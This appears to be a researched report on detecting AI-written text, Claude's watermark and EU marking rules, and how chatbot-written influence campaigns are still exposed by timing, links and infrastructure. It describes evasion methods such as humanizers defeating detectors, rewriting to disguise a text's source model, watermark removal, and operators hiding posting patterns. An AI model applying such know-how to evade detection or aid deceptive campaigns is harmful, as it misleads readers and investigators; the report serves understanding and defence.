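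Van Nuenen found the opposite shift in personal stories, where newer commercial models cut the share of function words by 8%. The two experiments used different models, and results varied even among the three AI editors that Shan and colleagues tested. GPT-OSS raised entropy, while the average edit lowered it. So there may be no single mark of AI editing for a detector to learn.

The next table compares the 14 features with EditLens, a neural network trained to estimate how much AI has edited a text. The scores are AUCs, where chance is 0.5.

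| Task | 14 features | EditLens | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated or human? | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edited or generated? | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Edited or human? | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

EditLens therefore detects signs of editing that the style counts miss. The separation grew as the edits became heavier, which counts against Malik and Awan's suggestion of double erasure. But at the setting where EditLens caught 91% of edited texts, it also flagged 5% of unedited ones. If an assistant had edited one letter in ten, about a third of the letters flagged at that setting would be purely human.

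### Naming the company behind a text

General-purpose chatbots are now about as good as specialised detectors at identifying AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues tested both on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. Even with no errors in 9,687 texts, a detector's true error rate could still be about three in 10,000. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about thirty.

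The chatbots are also cheap. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 at list prices with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 with Pangram, so an employer can easily test whether an anonymous complaint is AI-written.

The researchers then had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They asked five models which company's model had written a given text, without giving them a list of candidates.

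| Judge | Right company, texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Right company, texts by the other eight companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The clues included punctuation. Claude puts spaces around its dashes, GPT models leave out the comma before the last item in a list, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. Naming the model itself was much harder. Fable identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company.

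Each of the three best judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on another model's output, and a model trained that way could inherit Claude's habits. Whatever the cause, a confident verdict of "Claude" can be wrong when the writer used an open model. All these texts were generated from scratch, so the test does not show how often a judge could name the assistant that had polished a person's letter, where the person's own words dilute the clues.

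Even correctly identifying the tool usually reveals little about who the writer is. Suppose that at Alice's company of 100 people, 60 use ChatGPT, 30 use Gemini, eight use Claude and two run a model on their own computers. Learning which tool produced her letter gives Bob 1.4 bits of information on average, and he needs 6.6 to single out one employee. But if the tool was Claude, he has only eight suspects, and if it was a local model, he has two. Knowing the tool also saves an adaptive searcher from guessing which one to run the suspects' old emails through.

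A writer could try to mislead such a searcher. Yuan and colleagues used a small model to disguise one chatbot's summaries as another's. Their classifiers, built to recognise four companies' models, were right 85.9% of the time on untouched summaries. After rewriting, the classifiers named the company the researchers had chosen as a decoy 60.8% of the time across four kinds of text, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier method. The researchers conclude that evidence from wording alone can mislead about a text's source even when it is accurate on unmodified text. They did not test company logs or signed records, which rewriting cannot change.

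### Whose ideas?

A person can write up a model's ideas by hand, or have a model write up their own ideas. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to identify where a text's ideas came from, regardless of its wording.

IdeaLens first has a language model reduce a document to an outline that gives each passage's role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content. During training, another model paraphrased the outlines to remove the original phrasing. IdeaLens learned from the outlines of about a million web pages that Pangram had labelled as written by a person or by AI. The researchers assumed that the ideas on each page came from the same source as the words. As a check, they trained a second detector on the full text of the same pages, with the same labels, and its verdicts depended on the wording, as Pangram's do.

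| Text | Source of the ideas | Flagged by Pangram 4 | Flagged by IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays after minor corrections by AI | Person | 54.6% | 0.5% |
| Essays after an AI rewrite that kept the content | Person | 94.3% | 2.6% |
| AI text written from a person's full outline | Person | 92.4% | 6.8% |
| Stories people wrote from an AI's outline | AI | 8.0% | 68.0% |

The last row is the weakest evidence because it covers only 50 stories by 17 computer scientists. The other rows show that IdeaLens separates ideas from wording well.

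IdeaLens tends to score texts as human when they discuss drawbacks and open problems or mention sources a reader could look up. A searcher could therefore use it to judge whether the details in a polished post are probably the writer's own and worth following up, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Detecting ideas does not settle disputes about who deserves credit. In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and the *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine view. IdeaLens estimated a 98.3% probability that the ideas also came from an AI. Rajendhran and colleagues caution that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote the piece.

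### Polished prose and false accusations

Whether a detector flags text that a person wrote and a model tidied depends largely on what the detector counts as AI. Desai and colleagues' benchmarks class any human text that has been through a language model as AI prose, and in one collection the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing passes a threshold.

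*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) measured how often detectors flag writing that people would regard as their own. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash refine 642 abstracts of published papers, half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined older abstracts and 80% of the refined newer ones, while GPTZero, another detector, flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the older abstracts in their original form.

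Karr and colleagues then ran the texts through a commercial "humanizer", software that rewrites text to get past detectors, and fewer than 4% of the AI versions were still flagged. They conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors, because the model was told to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human. That goes well beyond fixing grammar, and a university could reasonably want to know about it.

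Humanizers do not always work either. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that GPTZero classified as AI-generated 65.6% of reviews that a person had written, a model had polished and a humanizer had then reworked. Someone who uses a humanizer to hide a little polishing can therefore appear to have had a model write the whole text.

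A separate class for polished text helps detectors. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector that has one. That detector judged 90–100% of peer reviews by language models to be AI-generated, but at most 3% of human reviews that a model had polished, and it flagged no unpolished human reviews. Its developers merge the polished class with the human one in their public demonstration, so only generated text counts as AI.

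Some people are more likely to be flagged even if they don't use AI. In Karr and colleagues' sample of recent, unmodified abstracts, Pangram flagged 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Some of the theologians may have used an assistant, but scores were also higher for abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary. *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of false positives on academic writing by non-native English speakers, concludes that tests of a detector's fairness must account for professional human editing.

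An accusation of using AI can harm a writer even when it fails. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, was mocked for simply asking Claude about it. The author was cleared of misconduct and won, but first had to defend their work in public. Accused students risk their degrees, so Karr and colleagues want universities to look at drafts and revision histories before punishing anyone.

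An error can also mislead a search for an author. If a detector wrongly flags a letter Alice typed herself, Bob may rule her out because she never uses an assistant, and suspect a colleague who does.

### How Claude's watermark works

A watermark avoids some of these mistakes because a company adds it on purpose. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method the company announced in August, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

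A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it could continue with *overcast* or *grey*. Normally the model picks between them using a random number, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The result looks just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can recompute the choices and check how many match the text.

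Watermark detection depends heavily on the length of the text. In a simplified example, ordinary text matches the key at half of the free choices and watermarked text at 60%. The standard deviation of the number of matches in ordinary text is half the square root of the number of choices.

| Text | Free choices | Choices made by the model | Expected matches above chance | Standard deviations above chance |
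|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note by the model | 25 | 25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Long letter by the model | 400 | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| Long letter by a person, proofread by the model | 400 | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |

Ordinary text would reach four standard deviations about once in 30,000 times, so the second row is strong evidence. The other two rows provide almost none. These rates are invented for illustration, and Anthropic's documents give no detection rates.

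When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detectable. A translation always carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. A heavily edited text may carry it too, so detecting it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Heavy rewriting therefore hides a writer's style best but also leaves the clearest watermark.

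Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own releases could add an AI signature to them. Anthropic says that translations will certainly carry the signature and that lightly corrected text is unlikely to.

The mark probably survives if the writer lightly edits Claude's text, but Anthropic accepts that replacing every word removes it. Yuan and colleagues cite published research on removing watermarks and on planting them in text that never had them.

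The watermark links text only to Claude. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that would reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. Readers can't verify this because only Anthropic holds the key. In principle, a company could use the same technique to trace text to individual accounts by giving each customer a separate key.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models whose output is marked, some of them released long before August. The page says the marking applies worldwide and in every Claude product. The mark is less reliable under some settings on six older models. Users cannot turn it off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

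Few people can check for the mark, however, because the detector is in private preview. It is available to organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Bob probably could not run Alice's letter through it. A newspaper that received the letter might be able to, and could take the mark as a sign that somebody had made the story up.

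### What European law requires

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires AI providers to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, so that others can detect the output as "artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

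The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies can comply. Under the code, text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) should carry an imperceptible watermark. For plain text a watermark alone is enough, because plain text cannot carry metadata. The code is voluntary, but about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that accepted the code's rules on marking.

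Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A company could therefore leave a corrected letter unmarked. Stephenson Harwood, another firm, reports that the Commission's guidelines also exclude AI translations and short outputs such as captions. Claude marks translations anyway, because its watermark works inside the model, whatever the user's task. A writer therefore can't assume that an exempt text is unmarked.

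### What the operator knows

The company that runs an online assistant may be able to identify a writer even though its watermark does not. It receives the draft, often with the names and details the writer wants removed, and sends back the rewrite. It may also know the user's email address, payment card and network address. Someone able to search those records for two sentences from an unsigned letter would not need writing samples or a list of suspects, because a run of about twenty words rarely occurs twice by chance.

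European rules give companies a further reason to keep such records. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ notes that the final code treats logging as a complement to watermarks. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq about an earlier draft, a company can use its logs to confirm later that its system produced something when marks are unreliable, as they are in text. Such a log need not contain the user's name, but anyone who can connect an entry to an account can identify the writer.

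Investigators can use a watermark to identify which company to approach. A police force with access to Anthropic's detector could learn that Claude had probably worked on a letter, then ask a court to order the company to produce the matching conversation and the account behind it. The attempt fails if the company has deleted the conversation, the account can't be traced to a person, or the court refuses, as the appeals court did when Machine Zone wanted Glassdoor's records. Unlike Glassdoor, which held only the finished review, an AI company may hold every draft.

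If Bob's company supplies the assistant, he may not need a court, because business accounts can let administrators read or export employees' conversations. If Alice uses the office assistant to hide her style from Bob, she might give him access to her unedited draft.

### Running a model locally

A writer who runs an open model on their own computer sends the draft to nobody, so there is no operator for a court to order or an employer to ask. The writer may also avoid a watermark. According to guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July, complete open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but bare models and other components need not, although the Commission encourages their developers to build in marking. The writer also controls the software that picks each word and could choose software that adds no mark.

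Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was one of the small models that hid writers' identities best in Haining Wang's tests, but Shan and colleagues' simple classifier recognised its text as AI-generated 97.8% of the time. The model wrote that text from scratch, and a paraphrase of somebody's letter might be harder to spot. Still, a writer who chooses a small local model because it disguises them well should expect some readers to find out that they used AI.

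Judges in Desai and colleagues' test rarely recognised which company had made an open model, and often named Anthropic or OpenAI instead. This mistake can protect a writer who used an open model but put a colleague under suspicion, since Bob would start with the people who use Claude.

The computer itself may store the draft, the model and a history of the model's use. On an office laptop, all of that belongs to the employer, and writers can keep a draft from the company only by using their own computer.

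## Influence campaigns written with chatbots: what still exposes them

In an influence campaign, a small team runs many accounts that pretend to be independent people in order to mislead. Platforms call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The team doesn't want anyone to notice that the accounts belong together. If AI assistants make everyone's prose alike, investigators will find it harder to link such accounts by style, just as Bob will find it harder to match Alice's letter to her emails.

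Influence campaigns now routinely use chatbots. Meta found generative AI in every covert network that its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes removing from Facebook and Instagram. The campaigns also need far fewer people. Before the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who used a script to have Claude write at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented news stories.

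### The signals

Investigators look for six main signals, and AI rewriting weakens only three of them.

| Signal | What investigators look for | Effect of AI rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | The same sentences on many accounts or sites | Removes it almost for free |
| Language errors | Mistakes that reveal a foreign writer | Removes them wherever the operator uses the model |
| Shared style | The same writing habits in supposedly different people | Replaces the operator's habits with a model's, which many genuine users share |
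| Timing | Accounts that act within minutes of each other or date from the same few weeks | None |
| Shared links | Accounts that promote the same obscure sites | None |
| Infrastructure and payments | Common hosting, devices, network addresses or payment methods | None |

Language errors used to be among the easiest signs for an ordinary reader to spot. *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, an interview from Georgetown's McCourt School with the propaganda researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, contrasts older fake accounts, which misused slang and copied material, with generative AI, which can write convincingly for a particular community.

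Posting times can expose coordinated accounts because repeated coincidences are very unlikely. If two unrelated people each share the same link at a random moment in a day, the chance that they do so within three minutes of each other is about 0.4%. The chance that this happens with five different links is about one in 800 billion. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even if every pair had five links in common, the expected number of accidental matches would be less than one. Real people don't post at random moments, though. Thousands may react to the same news alert, so a match on a link to an obscure site is much stronger evidence of coordination than a match on a front-page story.

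### DCWeekly: new wording, same stories

DCWeekly.org looked like an American news site, but it belonged to a Russian operation that used it to spread invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after it adopted AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

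Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied stories word for word from other sites, mostly the Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. A web search for any sentence led to the original. Then they started using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite the stories, and the same search found nothing. Wack and colleagues could still often identify the original, because the rewritten story had the same facts, people, quotations and pictures and appeared on the same day.

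The wording itself exposed the operators only when they were careless. A few articles still contained GPT-3's notes about its instructions, and one note mentioned a context that favoured Republicans and Trump over Democrats and Biden. Other notes included importance scores for the source articles, which suggests that the operators also used AI to choose what to publish.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staff. They also showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. Because the researchers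 asked people to read an article, the survey doesn't show how many people the site persuaded.

The BBC, working with Clemson University, exposed the site in December 2023. Within months, several similar sites appeared, named after other American cities.

### Rewording the same post

A social media post contains fewer facts to match than a news article. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested what happens when a campaign rewords a post instead of copying it. They took copied posts from two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other spreading a Covid-19 conspiracy theory. To find the copies, they turned each post into an embedding of its meaning, linked posts whose cosine similarity was at least 0.9, and looked for clusters.

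GPT-3.5 then wrote ten versions of each post. The share of distinct words rose by 44% on average, while similarity in meaning fell by only about 7%. Dash and colleagues expect filters that look for near-duplicates to miss such posts. A search by meaning is more likely to find them, but it will also group posts by genuine supporters of a cause, who make the same claims.

The researchers tried five AI-text detectors on the election posts, and their average success on copied and reworded posts ranged from 51% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. One recognised 99% of the copied posts as human but fewer than 5% of the reworded ones as AI. Those detectors are now old, and Desai and colleagues found that current ones catch nearly all longer AI-written texts. But a post of a few dozen words gives any detector little to measure, and knowing that a model reworded it doesn't show that a campaign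 posted it.

Dash and colleagues also showed 1,200 Americans either copied, reworded or unrelated posts. Neither campaign version significantly increased belief in the false claims across the whole group. Reworded posts raised people's estimates of how much of the public agreed with the campaign, compared with unrelated posts. Copied posts did not raise them significantly, but the difference between the two versions was too small to rule out chance. Only the copied posts made people less willing to share the message, so rewording may help a campaign mainly by not putting readers off.

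### Seventy newsrooms and one advertising agency

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account at LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were original, and others were real news stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant to suit each audience, sometimes with opposite slants for different countries. Every site had invented journalists and its own X account, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the articles.

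The sites' publication times and infrastructure exposed the operators. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, changing only the tone for each region. Somebody in France had registered the domains within ten weeks, the sites shared one hosting set-up, and most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025. Better paraphrasing could have made the articles look less alike, but it would not have changed when they appeared or where they were hosted.

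Anthropic could also read what the operators had asked Claude to do, so an outsider would have had a harder job. Still, anyone can see publication times and look up a domain's registration date.

The network reached few people. Anthropic put it in Category Two of the six-category Breakout Scale, where Category One is for content confined to a single community on one platform. Most of the other operations Anthropic describes also drew little or no genuine engagement. Russian state media distributed material from the operations that reached the most people.

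### The Burke Institute and the mistakes outside the chatbot

The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that a group of ChatGPT users, very likely working from Russia, promoted the institute. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

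The clues were in text that ChatGPT had not written. An article about Germany on the institute's website mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several related languages, and "traffic-light coalition" usually refers to the German government of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals. An English or German speaker was unlikely to choose the Russian word, so OpenAI concluded that a machine had probably translated the article from a Slavic language. A Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet, whose logo came from one of the same ChatGPT users, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

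Copied articles also exposed the institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the website linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one, a study of migration policy, to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

The operators' prompts revealed their first language to OpenAI, though their posts hid it from readers. OpenAI's investigation began with the AI-generated posts and led to the website. The company then passed information to Meta, which removed 24 linked accounts and Pages from Facebook and Instagram. The Pages had about 200 followers in total, as did the Instagram accounts. The operators had also spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, paying mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Such payments leave records regardless of how well the posts are written.

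The campaign's typical social media posts got few views, but its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, so OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

Links between accounts can expose them even when the investigators' own chatbot wrote none of their posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a set of X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those posts. But the accounts kept reposting material from another network, whose operators used ChatGPT and probably worked in China. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. They were all created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a handful of times. X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's help. Most posts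 in the operation got little or no visible engagement.

These cases often depend on organisations sharing what they find. Anthropic investigated a campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, and another in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner. Governments may now contribute less. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), three parts of the US government, including the FBI and the State Department, have cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with companies.

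### When readers have only the text

Ordinary readers can't see hosting records or prompts, and they can miss a campaign completely. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. According to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025), they used dozens of accounts, and people reviewed the comments before they went up.

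The accounts used invented identities that suited their arguments. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* lists a male rape victim, a counsellor for victims of domestic violence and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. To tailor the comments, another bot searched the profiles of the people the accounts were answering.

Forum users award a symbol called a delta to a comment that changes their mind. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. In a draft of their results, the researchers put this at three to six times the human rate, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. That comparison is uncertain because the researchers chose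 which discussions to join and abandoned the study after the backlash.

The forum's volunteer moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers told them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

The experiment was harder to notice than most campaigns because its accounts argued about whatever people had posted, so they had no single message to repeat and no website to promote. A real campaign has to push something, which gives investigators a pattern to find. Still, the case shows that a forum full of practised debaters can read well over a thousand AI comments without exposing the accounts behind them.

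A chatbot can also fool people who know the supposed writer. Anthropic found that an operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had impersonated a real activist. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the contacts realised. Zeng and Nini found that verification software rejected GPT-4o's imitations of ordinary people, but people don't normally run such software on messages from a friend.

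### How a common style multiplies false alarms

Homogenization most hinders investigators who search a whole platform for a suspicious style. Suppose a campaign runs 1,000 of a platform's million accounts, and a style test flags 900 of them. If 1% of the 999,000 genuine users also write in that style, the test flags 9,990 of them too, and about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign. If AI assistants spread until 30% of genuine users write that way, the test flags 299,700 of them, and the campaign's share of flagged accounts falls to about 0.3%, even though the test still catches 900 of the campaign's accounts.

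Before the test, the odds that a given account belongs to the campaign are 1 to 999. The style test flags 90% of the campaign's accounts, so a positive result multiplies those odds by 90 when 1% of genuine users share the style, but only by 3 when 30% do. The style then loses nearly all its value as evidence, although it has some use alongside a stronger signal. The table adds a timing test that flags 80% of the campaign's accounts and one genuine account in 10,000, and assumes that the two tests' errors are independent.

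| Test | Campaign accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, shared by 1% of genuine users | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Style, shared by 30% of genuine users | 900 | 299,700 | 0.3% |
| Timing alone | 800 | 100 | 89% |
| Timing, plus the style shared by 30% | 720 | 30 | 96% |

The timing test does well because real people rarely act in step, and that would be true even if they all wrote alike. The figures are invented, but the effect is familiar to platforms. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that it had mistakenly removed fewer than one in 1,000 posts, yet those mistakes made up about one in ten of its removals. Those estimates cover every kind of rule-breaking, most of which is easier to judge than whether two strangers are secretly working together.

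A style test is most likely to harm people who rely on an assistant to write in a second language and people who hold the opinions a campaign is promoting. A platform that suspended everyone in the table's second row would silence more than 300 genuine users for every campaign account.

### Does a shared prompt leave a fingerprint?

Campaigns may leave a more specific trace than a chatbot's general style, because their operators reuse instructions. Anthropic found guidance files, some with lists of banned words, that operators had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The person behind the Kenyan campaign ordered political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template to advertise shops. The French agency's prompts set the length of its articles and required each to include three or four links to other pages on the site.

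Habits like these are much rarer than the ordinary style of Claude or ChatGPT. Suppose one prompt's pattern appears in half of a campaign's 1,000 accounts but in only one in 100,000 genuine accounts. On a platform with a million genuine accounts, a search for the pattern would flag 500 campaign accounts and about ten genuine ones, so 98% of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. The earlier experiment on imitations of bloggers supports this, since LUAR could usually identify which sets of posts had come from the same personalised prompt.

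But an investigator has to know the pattern before searching for it, usually after catching some of the accounts by other means. Genuine groups can share a prompt too, as when a charity gives supporters a template for writing to politicians with a chatbot. Operators can also vary their instructions, and several in Anthropic's cases asked Claude to remove the marks of automated text.

Using several models would blur the fingerprint further. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that more and more of the operators the company caught appeared to be doing this, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats the point. The operators had practical reasons, such as using ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator, so the disguise may be accidental.

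The company that runs an online assistant can read the prompts, as it can read Alice's draft. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic still connected them. For a campaign, this exposure may outweigh any disguise the assistant gives the prose. Running an open model locally avoids it, and OpenAI notes that the Chinese strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises this approach.

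### Behaviour can be disguised too

Meta concludes that detection by behaviour still works against campaigns that use AI, because it found the networks in its report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and links between accounts. That evidence covers only the networks Meta caught, not any that hid their behaviour successfully, and no company can say how many it has missed.

Some operators are learning to hide the posting patterns that expose them. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the contractor Two Six Technologies of fake accounts on X that promoted Russia or China between 2024 and 2026, found that the accounts now post more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts also go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep. The median number of languages used by pro-Russian accounts rose from two to six, probably because of AI translation.

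Looking human has a drawback, however, as the fake accounts halved their output over the same period. The number active each year stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. In every year studied, a typical account received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, some of them from other fake accounts.

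About 86% of the accounts flagged by Two Six Technologies' own models were flagged correctly, and the models found about 83% of the accounts they should have. The study left out accounts that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, and those accounts may be the best hidden.

Operators can also disguise their infrastructure. Meta caught an Iranian network that used proxy servers to hide its location and fresh devices to avoid links between its accounts, and another that kept separate devices and staff for each of its brands. But an operator's accounts must eventually work together, which makes them harder to disguise. One Israeli company, probably acting for several clients, used AI to write relevant comments from clusters of automated accounts, so no two comments had to match. Because the comments were meant to make the company's main accounts look popular, they kept appearing in the same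 places. Meta removed more than 1,200 Facebook and Instagram accounts in that case.

### Scams and fake reviews

Odd language also used to help people spot fraud. Criminals and spies now use language models to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, without the usual poor grammar, according to Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* (2026). Some also hold a realistic conversation over several messages before sending anything harmful. OpenAI found a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that was using OpenAI's models to work more efficiently and without errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to draw them in.

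Better language doesn't hide the scammer's eventual request for a password, a payment or a move to another app. Platforms can also look at how accounts were created, but criminals prepare for that. Meta removed about 575,000 accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan. Most had done nothing yet, and Meta thinks their owners were probably keeping them until they were old enough to look trustworthy. Age is therefore weaker evidence that an account is trustworthy than it seems.

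The same reasoning should apply to fake reviews. A seller who once posted the same praise under twenty names can now have a model write twenty different reviews in fluent English, so a shopper who looks for clumsy phrasing will learn little. The shop can still check whether the reviewers bought the product, whether their reviews arrived in the same week, and whether they all praised the seller's other products too.
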